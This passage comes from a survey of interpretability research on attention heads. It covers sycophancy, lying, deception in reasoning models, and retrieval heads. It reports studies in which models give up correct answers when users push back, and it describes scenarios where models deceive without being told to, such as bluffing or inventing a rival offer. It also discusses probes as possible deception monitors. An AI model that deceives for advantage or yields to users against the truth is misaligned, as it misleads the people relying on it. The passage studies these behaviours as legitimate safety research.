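Yang and colleagues also patched heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the opposite direction, from lying runs into honest ones. A handful of heads, mostly in layers 13 to 15, accounted for most of the effect on the answer, and patching them also reversed the truth direction. Patching the same number of random heads had almost no effect. They didn't repeat the patching on the Alice and Bob task, so it's unclear whether the same heads are responsible there.

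To study false beliefs, they compared statements that the model judged wrongly in at least eight of ten attempts with statements it judged correctly at least that often. True and false statements were less cleanly separated in the first group, and no single direction described the difference well. This fits the idea that lying transforms a fact the model has, while a confident error often involves no clear representation to transform. The evidence on sycophancy is weaker. The truth direction also appeared to turn when a system prompt told the model to agree with the user, but randomly shuffling the true and false labels often produced an equally large turn (p = 0.63).

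### Giving way when the user objects

Sycophancy usually occurs without any instruction to agree. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma-3-4B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, then responded to each answer with a mild objection such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma changed a correct answer to an incorrect one on 21% of the questions and kept a correct answer on 31%, so its sycophancy rate, the share of correct answers it abandoned, was about 40%. It also changed an incorrect answer to a correct one on 11% of the questions.

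Genadi and colleagues trained probes to distinguish conversations in which the model gave in to the user from those in which it held firm. According to the paper's abstract, the signal is most linearly separable in the attention heads. But in Gemma, a probe on the residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15 and one on the MLPs reached 97.3% at around layer 10, so probes on the heads could hardly have been much more accurate. The signal is more concentrated in the heads. Only a few of them, mostly in the middle layers, predict sycophancy well, whereas the residual stream does so from the early layers on.

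The heads did stand out when the researchers pushed activations away from the sycophantic direction. The table shows the sycophancy rate on TruthfulQA after each intervention.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Push selected heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Push heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
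| Push MLPs, probe direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Push residual stream, probe direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |

In Llama, steering the heads along a random direction produced a third of the improvement that the probes' directions did, so that third doesn't depend on what the probes learned. In Gemma, the improvement was smaller, but a random direction made results slightly worse. Steering several MLP layers at once often made the text incoherent.

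Genadi and colleagues point out that heads move information between tokens, so they may control how much the user's objection influences the second answer. This could explain why a few heads work better than the residual stream, which carries the same information. They compared the 32 heads in Gemma with the best probes to the 32 with the worst. While the model wrote its second reply, the best-probe heads attended mainly to the user's objection and to the model's own apologetic phrases, such as "You are absolutely right". The worst-probe heads spread their attention over the whole conversation. This difference is suggestive, but adding a vector to a head's output doesn't change where that head attends, so any benefit has to come from what later layers do with the altered output.

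Steering often did not remove the apology. When asked whether *T. rex* lived closer in time to *Stegosaurus* or to humans, the unsteered Gemma apologised and switched to the wrong answer, *Stegosaurus*. After steering, it apologised just as profusely but kept the right answer, humans.

Genadi and colleagues say their probes transfer well to other question sets, but they tested only steering, using the heads and directions found on TruthfulQA. Steering reduced sycophancy modestly. Gemma's sycophancy rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Llama's fell from 63.9% to 58.8% on MMLU and from 53.4% to 46.7% on ARC. Asking Llama to be truthful worked about as well on MMLU, giving a rate of 58.3%.

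Genadi and colleagues also compared their sycophancy heads with the truthful heads of Inference-Time Intervention. About a third of the top 32 heads, roughly 10, were on both lists. Gemma-3-4B has 272 heads, so two random lists of 32 would share about 4. The probe directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.22, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. One would expect a negative value if sycophancy moved the model away from truth, but −0.22 is weak. Steering towards truth made Gemma's first and second answers more accurate without reducing how often it gave way to pressure from the user. They concluded that accuracy and resistance to pressure depend on related but largely separate mechanisms.

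### The twelve-model comparison

Pandey (2026) reached a nearly opposite conclusion three months later in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*. Pandey ranked the heads of twelve open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, once for sycophancy and once for lying. In every model, many of the same heads were near the top of both lists.

The sycophancy prompts had the form "I believe the answer to this question is Sydney. Am I correct?", with a wrong answer in one half of the prompts and the right answer in the other. The lying prompts asked whether a statement was true or false, and used different facts. For each task, the score of head $h$ was

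$$s_h = \left\lVert\, W_O^h\left(\bar z^{\,h}_{\text{wrong}} - \bar z^{\,h}_{\text{right}}\right)\right\rVert$$

where $\bar z^{\,h}$ is the head's average vector at the last token of the prompt and $W_O^h$ is its output matrix. The score is therefore the size of the change in what the head writes when the prompt contains an error.

For each task, Pandey kept the top $\sqrt{N}$ heads of a model with $N$ heads, rounded up. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so each list had 32, and two random lists of that length would share one head on average. The actual lists shared 21, or 66%. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40% in Microsoft's Phi-4 to 87% in Gemma-2-2B, with a median of 67%. With a control task that involved no judgement of correctness, the overlap in Gemma-2-2B fell from 13 of 15 heads to 5. Replacing TriviaQA with Natural Questions hardly changed the rankings in the two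 models checked, and the new head scores correlated with the old ones at about 0.99 for both tasks.

The score measures size and ignores direction, so a head could rank high on both lists while writing unrelated things. Pandey checked this in six models by taking the cosine between what each of the top 20 heads writes in the two tasks. The averages ran from 0.43 in Qwen3-8B to 0.81 in Gemma-2-2B, or angles of about 65° and 36°. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to 90° apart, so the two signals are clearly related. But they aren't the same, since at least one of the top heads had a negative cosine in five of the six models. In Qwen3-8B, the values ranged from −0.27 to 0.80.

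The word "lying" is a bigger problem, because Pandey uses it for a signal that distinguishes true from false assertions, and in the main lying task the model isn't told to lie. Pandey ranks heads in both tasks by their response to an error in the prompt, so a large overlap isn't very surprising. The overlap supports the claim that the model registers the user's mistake. It is weaker evidence of which heads make the model agree, because the rankings never compare runs in which the model agrees with runs in which it objects.

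Pandey also ranked heads in seven models that had been explicitly told to assert a falsehood, which is closer to what Campbell and colleagues studied. The overlap with the sycophancy list was lower in this case, from 25% to 74% with a median of 36%, but still far above chance.

The interventions give some support to a shared mechanism. Setting the shared heads to zero in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on true-or-false statements barely changed (69% to 70%). The heads seem to help this model disagree with a mistaken user. Pandey also measured the causal effects of individual connections between heads in Gemma-2-2B, and the effects for sycophancy and for judging statements correlated at 0.99.

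Results were less consistent in other models. Qwen3-8B initially agreed with every wrong opinion, and zeroing its shared heads lowered that rate by 61 percentage points, the opposite of the effect in Gemma. Its true-or-false accuracy was 50% before and after, so the test couldn't have detected a loss of knowledge. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the shared heads' outputs with averages had no clear effect, which Pandey attributes to redundancy in large models. When Pandey ranked the heads of Llama-3.1-8B by activation patching instead of by the size of their output, the top 15 for sycophancy and the top 15 for lying shared only 3 heads.

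The twelve-model result is solid evidence of which heads respond to errors, but the paper's title goes further. A model can contain an error signal and still agree with the mistaken user. Only some of the experiments show that the signal affects the decision to agree, and it makes agreement more likely in some models and less likely in others.

### Why truth probes often miss sycophancy

If the same heads detect errors in both settings, a probe trained to recognise false statements should also recognise a user's false claim. An earlier paper, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying et al., 2026), found that it mostly didn't. Pandey reports the paper's AUROC scores as 0.59 to 0.62, where guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

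Pandey's own probes, trained on sycophancy prompts and tested on true-or-false statements, did better, scoring 0.83 to 0.85 in three models but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The proposed explanation is that a probe fitted to the whole residual stream picks up details peculiar to one task, while the difference of means keeps what the tasks share. This is plausible, but Pandey's appendix describes the successful probes as ordinary classifiers fitted to the residual stream, which should have failed if the explanation were right. The studies also differ in direction, since Ying and colleagues trained on truth and tested on sycophancy. The disagreement is unresolved, and even 0.85 is below the roughly 0.9 that Pandey thinks a working monitor would need.

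Two tasks can share heads without sharing a probe direction, because a head writes a vector with thousands of entries and can use one direction for errors in statements and another for something else. Pandey found an example in contested opinions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Many of the heads that ranked high for factual errors also ranked high for these opinions, but the direction they wrote in was almost at right angles to the one for factual errors.

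### A stated opinion and a bare objection

The results of Pandey and of Genadi and colleagues probably conflict partly because their prompts differ. The user in Pandey's prompts proposes a specific wrong answer, while the user in Genadi's only expresses doubt. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of prompt and found that the models' responses to them depend on largely different heads.

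Chen and colleagues worked with multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong once the user said, for example, "I believe the answer is (B)". Patching heads from the run without the opinion into the run with it shows which heads help to change the answer, but it also picks up heads that only output whichever letter the model has chosen. To tell the two apart, they made a third prompt with no opinion in it and swapped the letters of the right answer and a wrong one, so that the correct letter changed from D to B without any influence from the user.

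In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, heads from layer 17 onwards mattered in both comparisons, so they probably retrieve answers in general. A smaller group several layers earlier mattered only when the user had stated an opinion. The outputs of these "opinion heads" contained information about which answer the user had proposed but little about which one was correct. Ablating a few of them removed most of the sycophancy and reduced accuracy only slightly. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the signal was spread over more heads.

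Eight of the top ten early heads stayed the same when the user reworded the opinion to describe hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" instead of naming it. Eight also stayed the same when the user proposed the wrong answer in a second turn, but only four did when the user just asked "Are you sure?" Several of the heads that were new to the top ten in that case carried the original correct answer, and Chen and colleagues think these heads suppress it.

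They also argue that Pandey's heads reflect truthfulness more than opinion, because Pandey found them by comparing users who were right with users who were wrong. On this reading, some heads in a model respond to what the user thinks and others to whether it is true. Pandey's shared heads would belong mainly to the second group, and ablating them could still change how often the model agrees with the user.

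The two kinds of sycophancy also appear at different stages of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared base models with their fine-tuned descendants. Every base model already shifted its answer towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted further if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Abandoning an answer after a bare objection was largely absent from base models but present in every fine-tuned one. Yao's team measured answers and didn't examine heads, but behaviours that arise at different stages could easily use different heads. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divide sycophancy into three modes and also report distinct attention circuitry for each.

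### Deception without an instruction to deceive

Telling a model to lie makes an experiment cleaner, but safety researchers worry about models that deceive because they benefit from it. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) built five such situations for models that write out their reasoning before answering. In a card game called Bluff, a player puts cards face down and announces their rank, truthfully or not. The others involve a maze guide paid per instruction, a financial adviser on commission, a used-car seller, and a job candidate who may invent a rival offer. No prompt asks for deception, and the rules of each situation determine which outcomes count as deceptive.

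To find the sentence in the reasoning at which deception becomes likely, the researchers cut the text off after a given sentence, let the model continue 50 times, and counted the deceptive outcomes. If 10 of the 50 continuations are deceptive after one sentence and 32 after the next, the rate has jumped from 0.20 to 0.64. Merrill and Srivastava call a rise of more than 0.3 a deceptive commitment. Sampling error in the difference between two such rates is at most about 0.1, so a jump this large at a given sentence is unlikely to be noise. Depending on the model, between 16% and 58% of deceptive texts contained such a jump. In the rest, the shift was presumably more gradual.

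To find the heads involved, they compared the sentence that commits the model to deception with an honest continuation from the same point. Patching every head separately would be slow, so they used attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from the model's gradients. In its usual form the estimate for head $h$ is

$$\Delta_h \approx \left(z^h_{\text{honest}} - z^h_{\text{deceptive}}\right)\cdot \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z^h}$$

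where $p$ is the probability of the deceptive sentence. The first factor is how much the patch would change the head's output, and the second is how sensitive the sentence's probability is to such a change. This assumes that the effect grows in a straight line, which is less accurate for large changes, so Merrill and Srivastava used it only to rank the heads and then carried out the actual patches.

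They chose heads using only Bluff, taking the smallest top-ranked set that at least halved the probability of the deceptive sentence. Across four models, this gave between 8 and 128 heads, or 0.8% to 8.3% of the total. They then tested the same heads in the other four situations, where patching reduced the probability of the deceptive sentence by 31% to 77%, about as much as on new examples of Bluff (45% to 75%). Patching random heads usually reduced it by less than 15%. Heads chosen on a card game therefore also affect deception in sales talk and salary negotiation, which is better evidence of generality than most studies in this area offer.

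In one control, Merrill and Srivastava took the average difference between deceptive and honest activations from unrelated texts and added it to the selected heads. This pushes the heads towards deception, so it shouldn't make a deceptive sentence less likely. It reduced the sentence's probability by 1% to 21% in most of the models, but by 51% in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, where the honest patch reduced it by 77%. Much of the honest patch's effect in that model may therefore come from disturbing heads that any sentence depends on.

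Making one deceptive sentence less likely also doesn't guarantee an honest outcome, because the model can deceive in other words. The researchers tested this in one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, by steering the selected heads towards honesty for the first 50 tokens after the cut and then letting the model continue without steering. The share of deceptive outcomes fell from 63.0% to 51.9% on average, and it fell in all five situations. They consider this drop a lower bound, since the model can return to deception once the steering stops. The labels are also imperfect. The maze guide counts as deceptive whenever it recommends a move that isn't on a shortest path, so some of its "deception" may be poor navigation.

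## Heads that copy information from the prompt

When a user pastes a long contract into a chatbot and asks for the termination date, the model has to find that date and copy it into the reply. Only attention moves information between positions, so some of the heads must do the copying. Wu, Wang and colleagues looked for these heads in eleven open models in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024). They found that about one head in twenty copies from the prompt with any regularity, and called these retrieval heads.

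The evidence is stronger for copying heads than for truthful heads. Wu and colleagues compared the heads they identified with random ones from the start, and later groups have repeated the comparison on newer models. But "factuality" in the title of Wu and colleagues' paper means agreement with the supplied text, which may be wrong.

### The needle-in-a-haystack test

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023, a researcher hides one sentence (the needle) in a long text about other things (the haystack) and asks a question that only this sentence answers. For one of their tests, Wu and colleagues hid a sentence that described eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day as the best thing to do in San Francisco, then asked the model what the best thing to do there is.

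A model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France may have copied the word from the prompt or remembered it from training. An odd needle makes memory a less likely source. Wu and colleagues checked by hand that the models couldn't answer the test questions from memory, so a correct answer had to come from the prompt.

### Scoring a head on literal copying

While the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if two conditions hold. The token must belong to the needle, and the position to which the head attends most must lie inside the needle and contain that same token. In a single trial, the retrieval score of head $h$ is

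$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h|}{|k|}$$

where $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of those for which the head got credit.

Suppose the needle is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day", with each word as one token, and the model recites all ten. As it writes "in" and "on", the head attends most to the first token of the prompt, so it gets no credit. As it writes "Park", the head attends most to "Dolores", which is in the needle but is the wrong word. For each of the other seven tokens, the head attends most to the same word in the needle, so its score is 0.7.

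The final score is the average over many trials, so a head that copies the whole needle in a tenth of the trials scores 0.1, as does a head that copies a tenth of the needle's tokens in every trial. Wu and colleagues describe a score of 0.1 as copying in at least 10% of the test cases, which is true of both heads but does not distinguish between them.

The score depends on where a head attends, not on what it writes, so in the earlier toy example it would favour head A, which attended to "drawer" without affecting the answer. It also covers only literal copying, so it can miss heads that retrieve by meaning, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out.

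An induction head can easily pass this test. After "Dolores", it attends to the "Park" in the needle, and if the model then writes "Park", the head has met both conditions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance but consider retrieval heads distinct, partly because their own study used larger models and different tasks.

Newer evidence suggests a close connection. *HeadMem* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects heads with a different score, which measures how strongly a head attends from the words of a question to the answer in a long text. On random sequences shown twice, the 16 heads selected in Llama-3.1-8B had an average induction score of 0.195, against 0.023 for the other heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, the selected heads attended to the matching word itself instead of the word after it. The selected heads in both models therefore find the answer by matching the question's words.

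### How many heads pass

Wu and colleagues wrote three sets, each with a question, a needle and a haystack. They ran each set at 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens and placed the needle at ten depths from beginning to end, for about 600 trials per model. The scores settled after a few trials. For Mistral-7B, using 100 needles instead of 10 did not change the results.

The eleven models were four base models (Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Yi-6B and Qwen1.5-14B) and seven variants, some larger and others trained further for chat or longer texts. The variants generally had the same retrieval heads as their base models. The table shows the range of results across models and the equivalent number of heads in a model with 1,024.

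| Average retrieval score | Share of heads | Heads out of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45–73% | 461–748 |
| Above 0, up to 0.1 | 25–52% | 256–532 |
| Above 0.1 | 3–6% | 31–61 |
| Above 0.5 (part of the previous row) | 0.1–0.8% | 1–8 |

Wu and colleagues count a head as a retrieval head if it scores above 0.1. The abstract gives the share of retrieval heads as "less than 5%", which is slightly too low for some of the models. A figure caption in the first version also gave the share of heads scoring above 0.5 as less than 5%. Wu and colleagues corrected this to less than 1% in the version they published in 2025.

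The threshold is a convention, and no gap in the scores separates retrieval heads from the rest. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) kept the threshold at 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, which gave 40 heads, but chose 0.05 for Qwen3-8B, which gave 79. Retrieval was concentrated in a few heads in the Llama model and more spread out in Qwen3 and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo-3.

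The list of heads also depends on the detection method. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, used a quicker score that checks whether a head attends most to the needle just before the model answers. Between 4% and 9% of heads passed in four models, three of which Wu and colleagues had not tested, which is consistent with the earlier results. Bayram then tried a stricter score based on attention from the answer tokens back to the needle. Only 22% of the heads on either list were on both in Qwen2.5-7B, and 47% in OLMo-2-7B. There is therefore better evidence that a small share of heads does much of the copying than there is about which heads they are.

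### Removing the heads

Wu and colleagues tested whether the models need these heads by ablating them (papers on retrieval heads usually call this masking), starting with the highest-scoring, and comparing the damage with that from ablating the same number of random heads. In a version of Llama-2-7B trained on texts of up to 80,000 tokens, needle accuracy was 63.6 without the top 20 retrieval heads and 94.7 without 20 random heads. Removing 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, brought accuracy below 50 in all three models tested, while removing 50 random heads did much less damage. Without its top heads, the Llama model gave a fluent answer that recommended going to the beach in San Francisco, which had no basis in the prompt.

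Two groups have since run similar tests on newer models. Bayram used a random five-character passphrase as the needle, so that a model couldn't guess it, and counted only exact matches as correct. Ma, Wang and colleagues used texts of 32,000 tokens and a mixture of tasks, including questions about encyclopaedia paragraphs. They drew their random heads from the same layers as the retrieval heads, to check whether removing any heads from those layers would do as much damage. The table shows accuracy or task score out of 100 after each ablation.

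| Model | Tested by | Heads removed | None removed | Retrieval heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Bayram | 87 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bayram | 58 | 100 | 58 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ma, Wang and colleagues | 16 | 71.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 (median) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ma, Wang and colleagues | 16 | 82.5 | 54.4 | 79.3 (median) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ma, Wang and colleagues | 64 | 82.5 | 7.1 | 48.2 (median) |

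Removing retrieval heads did more harm than removing random heads in every row, even though the research groups used different scores to select the retrieval heads. The size of the difference is less certain. In the last row, removing 64 random heads lowered the score by 34 points, so nearly half of the 75-point drop from removing retrieval heads could come from removing any 64 heads in those layers. The effect of removing 16 random heads also varied from set to set. In Llama-3.1-8B, the mean score across the 23 random sets was about 75, four points below the median, so removing some of the sets must have done considerable harm. A study that tested only one random set could easily have over- or underestimated the difference between retrieval and random heads.

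The attention of these heads alone can also locate the answer in a long text. Ma, Wang and colleagues used the attention of their 16 Llama heads to select 2,048 tokens from texts of 128,000 tokens. The selection contained the answer to 80.9% of the questions, compared with 69.3% for BM25, a standard search method that counts matching words. A developer who knows which heads retrieve could also save memory by storing far fewer keys and values for the other heads. A model normally stores them for every head at every position, which takes more than 50 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens in Llama-2-7B, according to Wu and colleagues.

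Ma and Okazaki had a model answer the same requests with its retrieval heads intact and with them ablated, then trained it to prefer the answers it gave with them intact. On texts of 128,000 tokens, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on a set of long-text tasks from 46.4 to 48.7, compared with 47.0 when they ablated random heads instead. In Qwen3-8B, where retrieval is spread more widely across heads, the method scored 45.6 and the version with random heads scored 45.9. Ma and Okazaki think the remaining heads in such models make up for the ablated ones, so the two sets of answers differ less.

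### Heads that always copy and heads that copy sometimes

Some heads copied from every needle, while others responded only to particular phrases, such as "eating a sandwich" or "in Dolores Park". To tell them apart, Wu and colleagues calculated each head's activation frequency, the share of trials in which it copied at least one token of the needle. A head that copies a tenth of the needle's tokens in every trial and a head that copies the whole needle in a tenth of the trials both have a retrieval score of 0.1, but their activation frequencies are 1 and 0.1 respectively.

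In the long-text version of Llama-2-7B, 12 heads were active in every trial of this test (an activation frequency of 1), and layer 16, head 19 was among the strongest. Yi-6B-200K had 36 such heads. Even these heads may miss many of the tokens in each trial. The other retrieval heads were active only in some contexts, which helps to explain why a model that has lost a few heads can still recall part of the needle.

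Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, tracked retrieval heads token by token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads met Wu and colleagues' two conditions at any given token, but 238 of the 1,024 heads met them at least once. The sets of active heads at consecutive tokens overlapped by the equivalent of about 6 heads out of 13.

They then ablated whichever heads were active at each token. They ran the model once to identify these heads, discarded the token it produced, and ran it again without them. This reduced needle accuracy far more than removing the same average number of top-ranked heads at every token. When they removed up to 20 active heads per token, accuracy fell from 100% to zero, even though several previously inactive top-ranked heads began to copy.

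This comparison favours the changing set because the researchers chose it by checking which heads attended to the token the model was about to write, which is impossible with a fixed list. Still, the result shows that a list of the top 20 heads leaves out many that contribute to particular words, so a monitor limited to those 20 would miss some of the copying.

### Three ways to miss the needle

Wu and colleagues sorted the wrong answers into three types and recorded where the retrieval heads were attending in each. In incomplete retrieval, the model gives only part of the needle. In one example, the model recommended going to Dolores Park on a sunny day but left out the sandwich, and the heads had not attended to the words "eat a sandwich". In wrong extraction, the model reports something irrelevant from the haystack, and the heads are active but attend to the wrong passage.

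The third type is hallucination, in which the model makes up an answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. When this happens, the heads attend mainly to the first tokens of the prompt. This default pattern, known as an attention sink, adds little to the output.

The model typically began to give incomplete answers once the researchers had removed the heads with scores above 0.4, presumably because the weaker heads could recover only fragments. As they removed more heads, it increasingly made up its answers.

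Wu and colleagues conclude that the activation of retrieval heads explains whether an answer is factual or hallucinated. This is partly true by definition, since a head counts as active only when the model writes a token from the needle. If the model writes a wrong answer such as "Golden Gate Bridge", no head can count as active, wherever it attends. Better evidence is that the heads attended to the start of the prompt during these errors, which the definition does not require. But this is still a correlation, and an error in an earlier layer may cause the heads to miss the needle.

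### Documents, reasoning and memory

Wu and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on tasks more ordinary than finding a sentence hidden in a document. For extractive question answering, in which the answer is a passage of the supplied text, they used news articles too recent for the model to have seen in training, and GPT-4 wrote the questions. They also used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MMLU, asking the model either to reason step by step or to answer at once.

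| Task | No heads removed | 50 retrieval heads | 100 retrieval heads | 50 random heads | 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on news articles (F1) | 55.7 | 47.5 | 32.3 | 56.7 | 55.4 |
| GSM8K, step by step (% correct) | 45.1 | 22.1 | 2.0 | 34.4 | 21.3 |
| MMLU, step by step (% correct) | 43.6 | 26.1 | 24.8 | 37.6 | 29.3 |

F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match the reference answer. The news results are the clearest, since removing even 100 random heads made almost no difference. Wu and colleagues report reductions of 9.2% and 23.1%, which are the differences in points from the random ablations.

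Removing retrieval heads also made step-by-step reasoning worse. According to Wu and colleagues, each step has to refer back to the question and earlier steps, and the model uses the same heads for this as for copying from a document. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, for a total of 540 metres. Without its top 100 retrieval heads, the model replaced these numbers with six sessions of one sprint each and answered 360.

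When the model answered without reasoning first, removing heads had little effect. Its MMLU scores stayed between 54.0% and 57.2% whichever heads were removed. Wu and colleagues infer that such answers come from knowledge stored in the model, probably in its MLPs. The GSM8K results can't support this conclusion, because even the intact model solved only about 2.5% of the problems without reasoning, which left little room for its score to fall.

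Removing random heads also harmed step-by-step reasoning a lot. Removing 100 random heads lowered the MMLU score by 14 points, and removing 100 retrieval heads lowered it by 19, so most of the damage wasn't specific to retrieval. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) contains a similar result for Qwen2.5-7B. Removing 50 random heads lowered its accuracy on maths problems in several languages from 24.7% to 13.1%, and removing 50 retrieval heads lowered it to 4.2%. On reading comprehension, removing the random heads lowered the score by less than one point out of ten, while removing the retrieval heads lowered it by nearly seven.

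The length of the answers may explain part of this. An immediate answer to an MMLU question can be a single letter, but a chain of reasoning has many tokens, and one bad token can spoil everything after it. Any damage to the model would then show up more in step-by-step answers. In another of Wu and colleagues' examples, a problem about the cost of clothes, the ablated model left out the price of the shoes, which is a failure to retrieve. It also calculated 3 × $16.50 as $59.10 instead of $49.50, which suggests that the damage was not limited to retrieval.

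Wu and colleagues also say that retrieval heads affect the model's factuality but not its command of language. The answer about the beach fits this claim, but some answers in their appendix, produced with 100 retrieval heads removed, fit it less well. When asked about an invented desert described in the prompt, the model wrote about gnomes and "a key to D Vixen". With 100 random heads removed instead, it summarized the description sensibly.

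### Faithfulness and truth

Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, call an answer unfaithful if any sentence in it contradicts the documents given to the model or can't be verified from them, even if that sentence is true. A false sentence copied from the documents counts as faithful. When they removed up to 100 retrieval heads from Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, long answers became less faithful, while removing random heads had no significant effect.

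The needle test measures faithfulness to the prompt. The score doesn't depend on whether eating a sandwich in Dolores Park is the best thing to do in San Francisco, and a needle that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome would work just as well. Wu and colleagues write in places that the active heads make a model faithful to the input document, and their experiments support this more limited claim.

A method called DeCoRe makes the difference measurable. Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, run a model with and without its retrieval heads and favour the tokens whose probability depends on those heads. The new probability of a token $x$ is proportional to

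$$\frac{p_{\text{intact}}(x)^{1+\alpha}}{p_{\text{ablated}}(x)^{\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose the prompt says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and the intact model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "Rome" 0.4. Without its retrieval heads, it relies more on memory and gives them 0.8 and 0.1. With $\alpha = 1$, "Paris" gets 0.5²/0.8 ≈ 0.31 and "Rome" gets 0.4²/0.1 = 1.6. These invented numbers make "Rome" about five times as likely as "Paris", so the method has made the answer more faithful and less true.

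NQ-Swap tests this kind of case. It replaces the correct answer in each supplied text with another name, and a model gets credit for giving the replacement. TriviaQA supplies no text here, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a fixed $\alpha$ and for Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which shifts the activations of heads linked to truthfulness.

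| Method | NQ-Swap: follows the altered text | TriviaQA: remembers the answer | TruthfulQA: answers truthfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 56.6% | 80.7% |
| DeCoRe | 64.4% | 56.9% | 80.8% |
| ITI | 51.1% | 48.4% | 87.5% |

DeCoRe made the model follow altered texts more often but barely changed its recall or its TruthfulQA score. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that answers from memory depend little on retrieval heads. ITI had nearly the opposite effect. It raised the TruthfulQA score but lowered the other two measures. The table shows that a model can become more faithful to a given text without becoming more truthful, and the reverse. It can't show that the two kinds of head are separate, because the two methods intervene in different ways.

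Models often repeat errors in a supplied text even when they can otherwise give the correct answer. In *From Architecture to Output* (2026), every attention-based model with at least 410 million parameters repeated a false fact planted in a 31-line text on at least 94.6% of the test items. For facts the models otherwise got right, the rate was between 93.5% and 100%.

Lin, Li and colleagues suggest that a factual claim made while no retrieval head is active may be a hallucination. A monitor that looks for such claims could help when the answer should come from a document, as in a summary of a contract. In open conversation, it would also flag correct answers from memory, and it would miss any falsehood that the model copied from the prompt.

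## Heads that retrieve meaning rather than exact words

Suppose a contract says that an agreement "ends on the last day of the second quarter", and a user asks for the date. The model should answer "30 June", which appears nowhere in the contract. Some head still has to carry information from that clause to the position where the model writes its answer. Wu and colleagues' retrieval score leaves this out because it counts only cases in which the head attends to the same token that the model writes.

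Gema and colleagues measured how much this matters using NoLiMa, a version of the needle test in which the model must infer the answer from the needle's meaning. The top copying head's score fell from 0.97 on the ordinary test to 0.03 on NoLiMa. They attribute the drop to the scoring rule rather than any change in how the model retrieves.

Newer scores don't require exact copying. They select largely different heads, and removing those heads often does more damage.

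### Attention from the question to the passage

*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* introduced a score based on how much attention flows from the words of a question to the passage that answers it. For a question with tokens $q$ and a relevant passage $D$, the score of head $h$ is

$$\text{QRscore}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i \in q}\,\sum_{j \in D} A^{h}_{i,j}$$

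where $A^h_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from question token $i$ to passage token $j$. If a question has four tokens, and they give the passage 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% of their attention, the head scores 0.25. The final score is the average over many questions, and the paper calls the top-scoring heads QRHeads.

This score counts attention to any word in the passage. It also doesn't depend on what the model writes, so computing it requires knowing which passage is relevant but not what the correct answer is. The researchers used 70 questions from the LongMemEval benchmark. Each question is about a long chat history and can be answered from a single part of it.

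In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 QRHeads were also among the top 32 copying heads. Chance would give about one, so the lists are related but mostly different. Masking the 32 QRHeads made the model fail almost completely on the ordinary needle test, while masking the 32 copying heads did much less damage, even though the researchers had selected the copying heads on the needle test itself and the QRHeads on chat histories. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking 16 QRHeads also did more damage than masking 16 copying heads, but the difference was smaller at 32.

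The new method changes both the score and the texts used to select heads. To separate the effects of these two changes, the researchers also computed QRscore on needle tests. They then used the attention of 16 heads to search chat histories and measured how much of the relevant material was among the top five results.

| Heads used for the search | Texts used to select them | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
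|---|---|---|---|
| 16 random heads | – | 59.8% | 57.2% |
| All heads | – | 73.2% | 67.1% |
| 16 copying heads | Needle tests | 81.5% | 70.7% |
| 16 QRHeads | Needle tests | 83.4% | 79.7% |
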